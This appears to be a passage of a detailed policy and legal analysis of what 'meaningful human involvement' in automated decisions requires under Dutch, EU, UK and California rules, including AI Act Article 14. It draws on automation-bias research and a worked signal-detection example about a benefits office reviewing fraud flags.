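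The document sets stricter requirements for authority and timing than the guidelines do. A manager may have the right to reject an alert about a poorly performing employee, and may see at once that it concerns the wrong person, but not know how to correct it because nobody explained how. Staff may also be reluctant to use their powers if their organisation punishes mistakes harshly. A person who only checks a finished output, without knowing how it was produced, gets involved after the algorithm has in effect made the decision. The authority accepts that a thorough analysis at that stage can still be meaningful. It sets no minimum time per case because the right amount depends on the context.

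Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* dates the finished guidance to 23 July 2025. The consultation version was explicitly a tool rather than a checklist, so an office could answer some of its questions badly and still comply with Article 22. The guidance matters most as a sign of what the regulator will ask in an investigation.

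### The Uber fine, and a closer test of weak review

In August 2026 the same authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 on Uber. The board of EU data protection authorities (EDPB) summarises the case in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. When a driver's customer ratings were too low or Uber suspected fraud, its system automatically deactivated the account for a time. If low ratings persisted, it deactivated the account permanently. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, took to the French regulator. The Dutch authority handled them because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

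The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022. The authority found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had told drivers too little about such decisions. Uber has since stopped the violations and has appealed against the fine. No court has given a final judgment yet.

The fine shows how expensive it can be to have no human in the decision. It is much weaker evidence of how good a human's review must be, because the authority found that the decisions were *fully* automated and did not rule on whether a brief review would have been enough. The 2023 appeal ruling is better evidence on that point, because Uber pointed to actual employees and the court found their part insufficient. In *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, Hennis (2026) concludes from the fine that the duty to provide meaningful human involvement does not follow the EU AI Act's division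 between developers and users of AI, since Uber had built its own system and still owed drivers that involvement.

The dispute between the Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, and the regulator comes closer to the problem of weak review. In its response, the Belastingdienst lists the regulator's concerns about how the tax authority selects people for checks. One is that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the Belastingdienst had not yet been able to demonstrate it. Being able to demonstrate it matters because an inspector cannot distinguish staff who read every file but keep no record of doing so from staff who read nothing.

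### Britain: the qualifier becomes law

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The statute now includes the word "meaningful", which European regulators had read into the earlier law. But the test now matters less, because organisations may automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards, according to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the data protection regulator. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive categories of data, such as health data. A British benefits office that makes decisions without meaningful human involvement would therefore often have to provide safeguards for claimants, while a Dutch one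 might have to stop making decisions that way.

Parliament left "meaningful human involvement" undefined. In a House of Lords debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones objected that this would create legal uncertainty, and supported an amendment to cover "predominantly" automated decisions as well. The government preferred to let ministers define meaningful involvement later through secondary legislation, and Article 22A does not include the amendment. The change would have brought British law closer to the SCHUFA judgment, since a decision can depend mainly on a score even when someone reads it before signing.

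In the meantime the ICO's draft of March 2026 supplies five criteria. A human should:

- assess and review the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome;
- have the ability to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- weigh the relevant information behind the decision.

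The human should apply these criteria to every decision about a person before it takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record of how the human was involved. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement. The ICO adds that organisations must consider how far a decision relies on profiling, because reviewers often find a complex profile hard to explain or challenge.

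The draft also rejects ad hoc spot checks, since the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. This follows from the wording of the law, but it can penalise a sensible use of time. Of the 1,000 flagged benefit claims, 150 came from people who had recently moved, and 60 of the system's 100 errors were among them. An officer with 83 hours could spend 33 minutes on each of those 150 claims and ignore the rest. She might well clear more honest claimants than a colleague who spends five minutes on every file, but the other 850 decisions would all be solely automated. The legal test depends on whether a person took part in each decision, so a process that avoids more errors can still do worse on it.

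One of the ICO's own examples shows why the fifth criterion matters. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and the HR manager issues a warning after reviewing the data. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. The case is almost the same as the Dutch example of the warehouse worker, except that the Dutch reviewer knew about the dentist's appointment. A manager who reviews only the clocking-in data can confirm that the employee was late but will not discover why. The ICO's criterion covers the data and factors "on which the decision was based". Read literally, this excludes evidence the system never had. The Dutch authority asks directly whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm.

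The British guidance may still change. ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, lists guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming, so the March text was evidently still a draft then. The regulator is also preparing a statutory code on the same subjects. Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026) reports that the regulator was collecting evidence on AI agents for the code that autumn.

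Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants stronger rules than these. Its September 2026 *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* called for clearer law and firmer protection against the misuse of automated decisions, and said that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" is not meaningful involvement. The ICO already takes that view, so the committee's statement mainly adds support for it. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* notes that the government's deadline for replying passed without any commitments.

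### An older duty to find out

British public bodies must also ask the right question when making a decision and "take reasonable steps" to obtain the information needed to answer it. This duty predates data protection law and applies whether or not the decision is automated. It comes from *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside Metropolitan Borough Council*, decided by the House of Lords in 1976 and usually cited from the 1977 law reports. The Lords ruled against the education secretary, who had ordered a newly elected council to go ahead with its predecessor's plan for comprehensive schools.

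This duty bears on whether the benefits officer knows enough. The man with the returned rental deposit still has an unexplained mismatch in his working hours, which his payslips would probably settle. If the office stops his income without asking for them, he can argue that it failed to make reasonable inquiries, whether the suspicion came from an AI system, a neighbour or the officer herself. But the duty is modest, because courts largely let the public body decide how far to investigate, and step in only if no reasonable body could have thought its inquiries sufficient. The duty also doesn't bind private companies.

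Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making*, a law firm's advice to councils, warns that an authority may have trouble defending a decision if it can't explain where the key inputs came from, or how relevant or good they are. This can happen even if the officer has taken every reasonable step with the claimant's papers, because nobody in the office may know what data the supplier used to build the score.

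*AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, includes this duty among several that opaque systems make harder to uphold. Public bodies must consider everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, use their powers for proper purposes, and not fetter or delegate their discretion. Lord Sales gives the example of an opaque algorithm that the Department for Work and Pensions used to choose which claims for universal credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, to investigate. A court would normally examine how officials reached a decision without reopening its merits. When officials have relied on a system that even its engineers struggle to explain, the court may need expert evidence and disclosure of code, which courts have traditionally avoided in judicial review.

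The duty to inquire may extend beyond the individual file. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* examines whether people can use this duty, among other routes, to challenge public bodies that fail to collect information about how their systems work overall. A benefits office that never checks a sample of its flags could make reasonable inquiries about every claimant and still not know that the system is wrong about 40% of those who have moved. Article 22 and its British successor concern a person's part in one decision at a time, so they barely address this kind of failure.

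### California: interpret, analyse, change

California's privacy agency defines human involvement in its regulations on automated decision-making technology, which businesses must follow from January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

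This is a compact version of the European test, and it is clearer than the British draft about what information the reviewer must consider. "Any other information" includes evidence from outside the system, so a manager with only the clocking-in data would have to consider the dentist's appointment too. The test is weaker on knowledge of the system, because a reviewer can know that a score of 95 means "high risk" and what to do about it without knowing how the system arrived at 95. The regulations apply to businesses, so they would cover a lender or an employer but not a public benefits office.

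The rules on this technology don't apply to a business whose reviewers meet the definition. An earlier draft also covered systems whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, but the agency dropped that wording in 2025. British ministers had resisted a similar extension to "predominantly" automated decisions, whereas the EU's court held that Article 22 covers scores on which someone draws strongly. The three jurisdictions use similar words for the human's part, but they differ considerably in how they treat an official who reads the score, thinks briefly and almost always follows it.

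SB 947, a 2026 California bill on automated decisions in the workplace, includes a duty to corroborate. Of the requirements discussed here, this duty comes closest to making comparison compulsory, because a person can corroborate an output only with something other than the output itself. How much it protects people depends on the second source. In the New York face recognition case, the witness corroborated the software's match, but the police had shown her the face that the software chose. A duty to corroborate also directs reviewers towards evidence that supports the output. Someone trying to corroborate a fraud flag will look for signs of fraud and may stop after finding an unexplained deposit. An innocent explanation in the same file helps the claimant only if the reviewer is also looking for reasons to doubt the flag.

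### How far the rules reach

All of these rules require at least some ability to assess the decision, because an official can't consider the relevant data without forming some view of whether they support it. The rules differ more on comparison with independent evidence. None of them requires a reviewer to reconstruct how the system produced a particular output. The most any of them requires is a general understanding of the system's logic. With that, the benefits officer would know that changes of address raise fraud scores, but not whether this claimant's move triggered the flag.

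| Rule | Information | Competence | Authority | Timing | Records | Abilities reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 with the 2018 guidelines | All relevant data | Enough to change the decision | To change the decision | Involvement must be able to influence the result | Degree and stage of involvement, in the impact assessment | Assess; compare, if the relevant data include outside evidence |
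| Dutch consultation document (advice) | All relevant factors, including some the algorithm lacks | Skill in the decision and a general understanding of the algorithm, if need be across a team | To override in practice, without fear of punishment | Before the final decision, preferably earlier as well | Written policy and impact assessment | Assess and compare; reconstruct in general terms |
| UK Article 22A with the draft guidance | Data and factors on which the decision was based | Training in the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | Discretion to alter the decision | In every case, before the decision takes effect | How the human was involved | Assess; reconstruct in general terms; compare only by implication |
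| UK duty to inquire (public bodies) | What reasonable steps would uncover | No separate standard | Lies with the body that holds the power | Before deciding | No separate requirement | Assess, especially whether the evidence is sufficient; compare where reasonable inquiry calls for it |
| California privacy regulations (businesses) | The output and any other relevant information | Ability to interpret and use the output | To make or change the decision | Before the decision, by implication | None in the definition | Assess and compare |

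## What does the EU AI Act require of human overseers?

Under data protection law, an organisation can often avoid the stricter rules by putting a person into the decision. The EU's AI Act largely prevents this. Its oversight duties apply to AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, policing and access to public benefits. A system's classification depends on its purpose. Human involvement does not change it, according to the European Commission's draft guidelines, which the lawyer Kowalski (2026) summarises in *AI Act*. A high-risk system must have human oversight to comply with the Act. The fraud system in the benefits example would very probably be high-risk, because the office uses it to decide whose payments to stop. Its supplier would be the *provider*, the body that develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the office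 would be the *deployer*, the body that uses it.

The Act also has a narrower exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, such as one that looks for anomalies in a bank's past lending decisions and passes them to a human reviewer. For such pattern-spotting systems, the exemption rests on the assumption that the output won't replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that people may over-rely on a system that is only meant to support them. The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies, and no authority checks this in advance.

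### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, sort the list into abilities to understand and abilities to act.

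The overseer must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and to monitor its operation for anomalies and unexpected performance. This is knowledge of the system in general. In the benefits office, it would include the fact that 40% of the flags on people who have recently moved are wrong, but not that one man's unexplained deposit came from his former landlord.

The overseer must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU law that names a cognitive bias, and the Act names only this one. No clause covers the opposite mistake, in which an overseer distrusts the system and rejects good outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have chosen to tolerate human error as long as it doesn't shift decisions to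 the machine.

Next, she must be able to interpret the output correctly, using any interpretation tools available. This requirement applies to individual cases, but it covers only the output. An officer can correctly interpret a score of 95 without opening the bank records, as long as she knows it means that the case resembles earlier frauds, not that there is a 95% chance of fraud.

The power to disregard, override or reverse an output applies "in any particular situation", so it concerns single decisions. The clause doesn't specify what evidence the overseer should have when she uses it. The last item, the power to interrupt the system through a stop button or something similar, concerns the system as a whole. In the benefits office, a manager who learned of the 40% error rate might use this power to suspend all flags.

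None of these clauses requires the officer to compare a flag with evidence from outside the system, or to reconstruct how the system produced it. They cover the basis of an individual decision only by implication, since nobody can sensibly decide whether to override an output without some view of whether it fits the case. Sterz and colleagues find one of their four conditions for effective oversight, causal power, in the clauses on overriding and stopping the system. They find little that directly corresponds to another, fitting intentions, because the law regulates what people do more than what they intend.

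The fifth paragraph adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by, for example, matching their faces against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This makes a human check of an individual output compulsory, whereas the fourth paragraph only makes one possible. Separate checks protect against one reviewer copying the other, but both reviewers can still accept the same error from the software, as two detectives might have done if each had compared the suspect's photo with Nijeer Parks's mugshot.

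EU or national lawmakers can also waive the two-person requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

### What the provider owes and what the deployer owes

The provider can build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. Under Article 13, it must also supply instructions for use that state the system's expected accuracy, any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy, the oversight measures and, "when appropriate", the system's performance for specific groups. For example, a provider that knew its fraud system performed badly for people who had just moved would have to tell the office using it. If the provider had never checked, it would have nothing to report under this requirement,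 although its other duties on testing and risk management might have required it to check.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. For remote biometric identification, the logs must show at least when each use took place, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the article lists only the purposes the logs must serve, such as identifying risks and letting the deployer monitor operation. A benefits system could probably serve those purposes without storing every value used to calculate each score, and the article doesn't mention recording which documents the officer opened. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If an office deleted them after six months, an officer asked to defend a decision a year later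 might be unable to reconstruct it.

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It must follow the provider's instructions and suspend use of the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed creates a serious enough risk. If the deployer controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This is close to a duty to assess the information behind a decision, but it falls on the organisation rather than the overseer and concerns the data in general.

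In a chapter described by Universiteit Leiden (2026), the legal scholar Melanie Fink groups the Act's requirements under three headings: the overseer's authority, understanding of the system, and working environment. Providers have the most influence over the overseer's understanding, while deployers control most of the environment. This makes the division of duties awkward. Corrêa and colleagues point out that the provider chooses the oversight measures but may know little about where the system will operate, while the Act treats the deployer as merely carrying them out. The Act doesn't require the two to work out the measures together before the system is used. It does require providers to monitor their systems after sale, but Corrêa and colleagues propose that the two start talking before the deployer first uses the system.

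The Act explicitly gives only the provider a duty to make overseers aware of automation bias, even though the deployer controls workload and working conditions, which contribute to it. Laux and Ruschemeier would therefore read Article 26 together with Article 14, so that the deployer shares the duty as far as it controls the causes. The word "support" in Article 26 allows this reading. It could also cover the time an officer has for each file, which the Act never mentions.

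The supplier's instructions could make comparison compulsory. If they required officers to read the bank records before confirming a flag, the office would have to organise the work accordingly. Whether the supplier must include such a requirement depends on what "effectively" means.

### Is it enough to make oversight possible?

Suppose the supplier delivers a system that shows a score and three factors. It has a working "clear" button and comes with a training slide about automation bias and a manual that gives the accuracy figures. Officers who use it still catch almost none of the wrongful accusations.

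On the weaker reading of Article 14, the supplier has complied, because the Act requires only that oversight be possible. The text gives this reading considerable support. Systems must be such that people *can* oversee them, and overseers must be *enabled* to do the things on the list. They must remain aware of automation bias, which is a weaker requirement than avoiding it. Oversight shall "aim" to reduce risks, and deployers are free to organise their own staff. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper that models penalties for failed oversight, states this reading when it says that Article 14 doesn't require a human to be present, only to be able to override. There is also a practical argument for this reading, since a supplier can't control whether an office gives its staff five minutes per claim or twenty seconds, and it seems unfair to hold the supplier responsible for what they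 miss.

Laux and Ruschemeier defend the stronger reading. They reject the argument that a provider need only enable awareness of automation bias and isn't responsible for whether overseers are actually aware of it, because Article 14 explicitly makes effectiveness the standard. They argue that the requirement of effective oversight is meaningless if nobody has to find out whether a measure worked. They expect some providers to treat the clause on automation bias as a duty to print a warning, but hold that it should require measures that make the bias less likely. If the bias still occurs, that could count as evidence of a breach, for which the Act provides substantial fines.

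Part of this dispute is about whether someone must look at every case. *Human oversight of AI systems*, on the legal blog In Principle, gives the example of a system that decides employees' pay rises. An overseer might never examine an individual rise and only check that the overall results stay within a set level of parity. Baum and Laux also hold that an overseer need not take part in each decision, but they think "effectively overseen" demands more than a person's presence. One can therefore accept oversight of overall results and still reject the weaker reading. The analyst who watches error rates across the benefits office must still be able to notice when they go wrong.

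The wording best fits a position between the two. "Enabled" makes it hard to blame a provider for every error an officer misses, since a well-equipped officer may still be careless. But the Act also requires that overseers be able to *properly* understand the system, *duly* monitor it and *correctly* interpret its output. If most trained officers misread the same screen, the system hasn't enabled them to interpret it correctly, whatever the manual contains. On this view, the Act requires that overseers have a real capacity to catch and correct errors under the conditions for which the provider designed the system, though it doesn't guarantee that they will always use that capacity.

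In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare two ways of checking compliance. An auditor with a checklist asks whether the overseer has been told about automation bias and whether there is a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs and override them accurately. A system that passes the checklist could still fail the test. But testing is expensive, results from one workplace may not apply to another, and it's unclear how often to repeat a test after software updates or staff changes. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two methods, using tests where a checklist leaves doubt. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

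The Act sets no minimum success rate for human oversight. Even a perfect reader of the benefits files couldn't be expected to identify more than 70 of the 100 honest claimants. If a test found that officers with the files identified 60 and officers with only the score and the factors identified five, it would be hard to call the second arrangement effective, even though both groups have the same button. The Act leaves open whether 60 would be enough.

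Sometimes there is no agreed answer to whether a system has made an error. In an example Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, a provider counts a hiring system as fair if it selects women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The overseer should object by the provider's measure, but she may reasonably think the selection fair, because inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on fixed ratios, so she isn't bound by the provider's number. If she accepted the selection, a tester would struggle to say whether she had missed an error.

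Proving a failure afterwards is harder still. It is rarely possible to tell from a single decision whether automation bias influenced it, and re-enacting the process as an experiment would cost too much in most cases. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists, who would review the working conditions and evidence such as time stamps that suggest inattention. They add that an organisation could meet all these duties and still make decisions that count as solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR, if the outcomes actually depend on the score.

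### The delay, the guidelines and the draft standard

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as the benefits system, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The law firm CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), which is promoted by Microsoft, attributes the delay to missing technical standards, national authorities that were still being set up, and too few bodies able to certify systems.

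The Digital Omnibus on AI did not change Article 14. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which marks amended passages in the consolidated Act, shows no amendments, and the wording is the same as in the original. But a new provision, included in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where it will limit requirements, potentially including those on oversight, for certain regulated products. It may limit them only where other EU product law gives equivalent or better protection.

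The delay also exempts more systems, because the rules don't apply to those already on the market before the new dates unless their design changes significantly. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, as warning that a hiring system sold before December 2027 may stay outside it indefinitely. But systems intended for public authorities have to comply from 2030, so a benefits office that buys its system in 2027 could use it for about three years before Article 14 applies.

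The Commission has not yet explained how it reads Article 14. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 cover which systems count as high-risk, and Kowalski reported in August that the final version was expected by the end of the year. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), separate guidelines will follow on the requirements and on the duties of providers and deployers. Such guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

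A technical standard may influence practice sooner. Once the EU formally recognises a standard under the Act, providers who follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. Its contents list, which the German standards body DIN publishes in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has separate clauses on how quickly an overseer must react, on overload, and on situations in which no human could intervene in real time. For biometric identification, the list includes mechanisms to keep reviewers independent of each other's judgement and other influences.

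The draft also has separate headings for "awareness of automation bias" and "testing for automation bias". The second goes beyond the wording of Article 14, towards the stronger reading. Laux and Ruschemeier had proposed in 2025 that the standards refer to current research on the bias, and doubted that anyone would want to require costly tests for every high-risk system. The draft is mainly for organisations that supply AI systems or put them into service, so a benefits office that only uses one would still have to work out for itself how many files an officer can properly read in a day.

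## How well do people catch a machine's errors?

An officer who has the file, the training and enough time may still confirm a wrong flag. Psychologists have studied why since the 1990s, at first with cockpit automation and later with medical software, risk scores and chatbots. In these studies, reviewers have caught anywhere from a fifth to more than two-thirds of the machine's errors, depending on their experience, the other evidence they had and the kind of error.

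### Following, missing and refusing

De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias, the over-reliance that the AI Act warns about. In an error of *commission*, a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. In an error of *omission*, a person overlooks a problem because the system didn't point it out. The officer makes an error of commission if she stops the income of the man with the returned rental deposit although his bank record names the landlord. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks a forged employer's letter because none of the three listed factors concerns it.

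The classic demonstration of both is *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), in which the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 undergraduates do a tracking task and watch a set of gauges in a very simple flight simulator. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced when a gauge needed attention. The gauges were always right, but the aid sometimes made mistakes. When it failed to announce a problem, its users noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When it gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, they followed it about 65% of the time, even though they could have checked the gauges at a glance.

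Expertise reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system, but the researchers had made some suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

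These radiologists were looking at the image they had to judge, so inattention probably doesn't fully explain their errors. The suggested grade may also have anchored their judgment, as a high fraud score can anchor an officer's. More time with the file would not necessarily help that officer.

Attention is a separate problem, and it gets worse as errors get rarer. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner found that volunteers doing a simplified version of airport baggage screening missed 7% of the targets when half of the bags contained one, and 30% when only one bag in a hundred did (*Rare items often missed in visual searches*, 2005). In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth calls the effect of having too little to do "vigilance atrophy", and warns that the same overseer can also have too much to verify, even on the same day. The benefits officer could well have both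 problems, because a thousand files are too many to read and nine out of ten need no correction.

People also reject good advice. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to ignore a system's recommendations after seeing that it can be wrong, even when it is more accurate than the person. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite experiments in which people knowingly gave up accuracy for some control over the result. The same officer can show both aversion and automation bias. After an embarrassing mistake about a claimant who had moved house, she might clear everyone who has moved but still confirm the other flags without reading them. An experiment that counts only how many wrong outputs people reject would therefore give a perfect score to someone who rejects everything.

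### Experienced staff and professional decisions

Participants in laboratory studies usually know that they are being tested and that nobody's income or exam result depends on their answers. In *When Machines Mislead*, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), who work for Duolingo, avoided this by hiding their test in people's ordinary work. Duolingo runs an online English exam that universities use for admissions. Software checks the rhythm of each candidate's typing for signs of copying from another text, and when it raises an alert, a trained proctor watches the recording and decides whether to uphold it. The researchers added fake alerts to 170 exam sessions that proctors had already cleared, then mixed these sessions in with genuine cases. The proctors, who didn't know about the experiment, rejected 50% of the fake alerts. The candidates kept their existing results.

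Ortmann Lee (2026) reports in *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* that the same proctors consistently scored above 90% on the company's routine accuracy measures. A reviewer can score well on these measures and still uphold half of the baseless alerts, because baseless alerts are rare in normal work.

Duolingo then changed its instructions. The original guidelines had listed irregular typing as a sign of copying, but the software had supposedly already detected this, so a proctor who noticed it again gained little independent evidence. The new guidelines dropped irregular typing, added the visible presence of an outside source, and told proctors to uphold an alert only if they saw suspicious behaviour in the video. In a second trial a few months later, with 170 sessions, proctors rejected 71% of the fake alerts. They also rejected 13% of the genuine ones, up from 9%. Because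 the two trials used different sessions at different times, the new wording may not explain the whole change.

Proctors seem to have checked alerts about some groups of candidates more closely than others. Under the original guidelines, they rejected 68% of the fake alerts about Western candidates, 40% of those about Indian candidates and only 18% of those about Chinese candidates. Under the new guidelines, they rejected 87%, 58% and 71% respectively. Each group had between 15 and 30 candidates, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap under the original guidelines is too large to be due to chance.

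The most encouraging field evidence comes from the child-protection hotline with the miscalculated risk scores, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the county introduced the tool. Staff saw a score from 1 to 20 and decided whether to send an investigator. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent investigators for almost 60% of those whose risk the tool had underestimated and about 30% of the others. The investigators' findings support these choices. Of the families they investigated in that range, they accepted for services more than half of those with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the others.

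The staff were worse at catching scores that were too high. The tool marked its highest-risk reports for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. They dropped 34% of all marked reports and 43% of those marked by mistake. This modest difference is the study's most relevant result for the benefits office, where every system error the officer sees is a false accusation. The study measured mistakes against the score the tool should have displayed, which could itself have been wrong about the child.

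The hotline staff had access to the original records, but it may also have helped that they learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who started the job once the tool was in use would do as well. An office that lets its officers' skills fade, or hires officers who have only ever worked from flags, can't assume it would get the same results.

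Other experiments have found professionals who hardly deferred to AI. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a 2023 experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done in an arithmetic task, or how much that applicant had paid back. About a third of the participants decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

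The professionals followed the two systems equally often. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. This small influence still changed who they chose. Participants without AI tended to favour women over men with similar profiles. This preference disappeared with the fair system and became a preference for men with the generic system. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, and that human oversight may not prevent discrimination.

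The experiment is a weaker test of whether people notice mistakes. Most participants would have earned more by always following either AI than they did by making their own choices, so someone who followed the generic system wasn't necessarily wrong about the applicants' performance. Participants had to decide whether to correct a system that was useful but unfair, and some said in interviews afterwards that they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The AI was also a simple statistical model trained on data from 528 people, far less capable than current systems.

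*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, also found no automation bias. The researchers showed Dutch participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In one experiment, 904 members of the public were more willing to follow a negative prediction when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern the researchers call *selective adherence*. They did not find this pattern among 1,345 civil servants, whom they tested shortly after a scandal over discriminatory fraud detection in Dutch childcare benefits. The scandal may have made officials more careful.

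These results may conflict because people had to answer different types of question. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, where there is a fact to discover, and algorithm aversion in predictions about what people will do. The later experiments largely fit this pattern. Reviewers deferred heavily when judging mammograms and exam recordings, and much less when predicting how applicants and teachers would perform. Whether a claimant has committed fraud is a question of past fact, so the benefits office should probably worry more about deference than about distrust.

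### Counting both kinds of mistake

A reviewer who rejects more wrong outputs may have become better at recognising them, or only more suspicious of all outputs. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use signal detection theory to separate the two. *Sensitivity* is how well an overseer can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and *response bias* is how readily she calls an output wrong. If an officer who reviews fraud flags only becomes readier to reverse them, she will clear more honest claimants but also more fraudulent ones. To clear more honest claimants without clearing more fraudulent ones, she needs greater sensitivity.

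Let *h* be the share of wrong flags that the officer reverses, and *f* the share of right flags that she reverses. She leaves 100(1 − *h*) honest claimants wrongly accused and wrongly clears 900*f* fraudulent claims, so the number of errors after her review is

100(1 − *h*) + 900*f*.

Without a review there are 100 errors. Her review reduces that number only if 100*h* is greater than 900*f*, so she must reverse wrong flags at more than nine times the rate at which she reverses right ones. Suppose she reverses half of the wrong flags and 10% of the right ones. She clears 50 honest claimants and 90 fraudulent ones, and errors rise from 100 to 140. If she reverses only 2% of the right flags, she clears the same 50 honest claimants but only 18 fraudulent ones, and errors fall to 68.

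The threshold changes if some errors matter more than others. An office might decide that wrongly stopping someone's income is five times as bad as missing a fraud. The damage is then 500 without review and 500(1 − *h*) + 900*f* with it, so review helps if *h*/*f* exceeds 1.8. With this weighting, the officer reduces the damage in both cases.

Sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*), where *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It is 1.28 for an officer who wrongly reverses 10% of the right flags and 2.05 for one who reverses 2%. Suppose the officer with a sensitivity of 1.28 becomes more reluctant to reverse anything. In the standard version of the model, she makes the fewest errors by clearing about 14 honest claimants and 8 fraudulent claims, which leaves 94 errors. That is down from 140 and slightly fewer than the system makes alone,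 but 86 honest people lose their income instead of 50.

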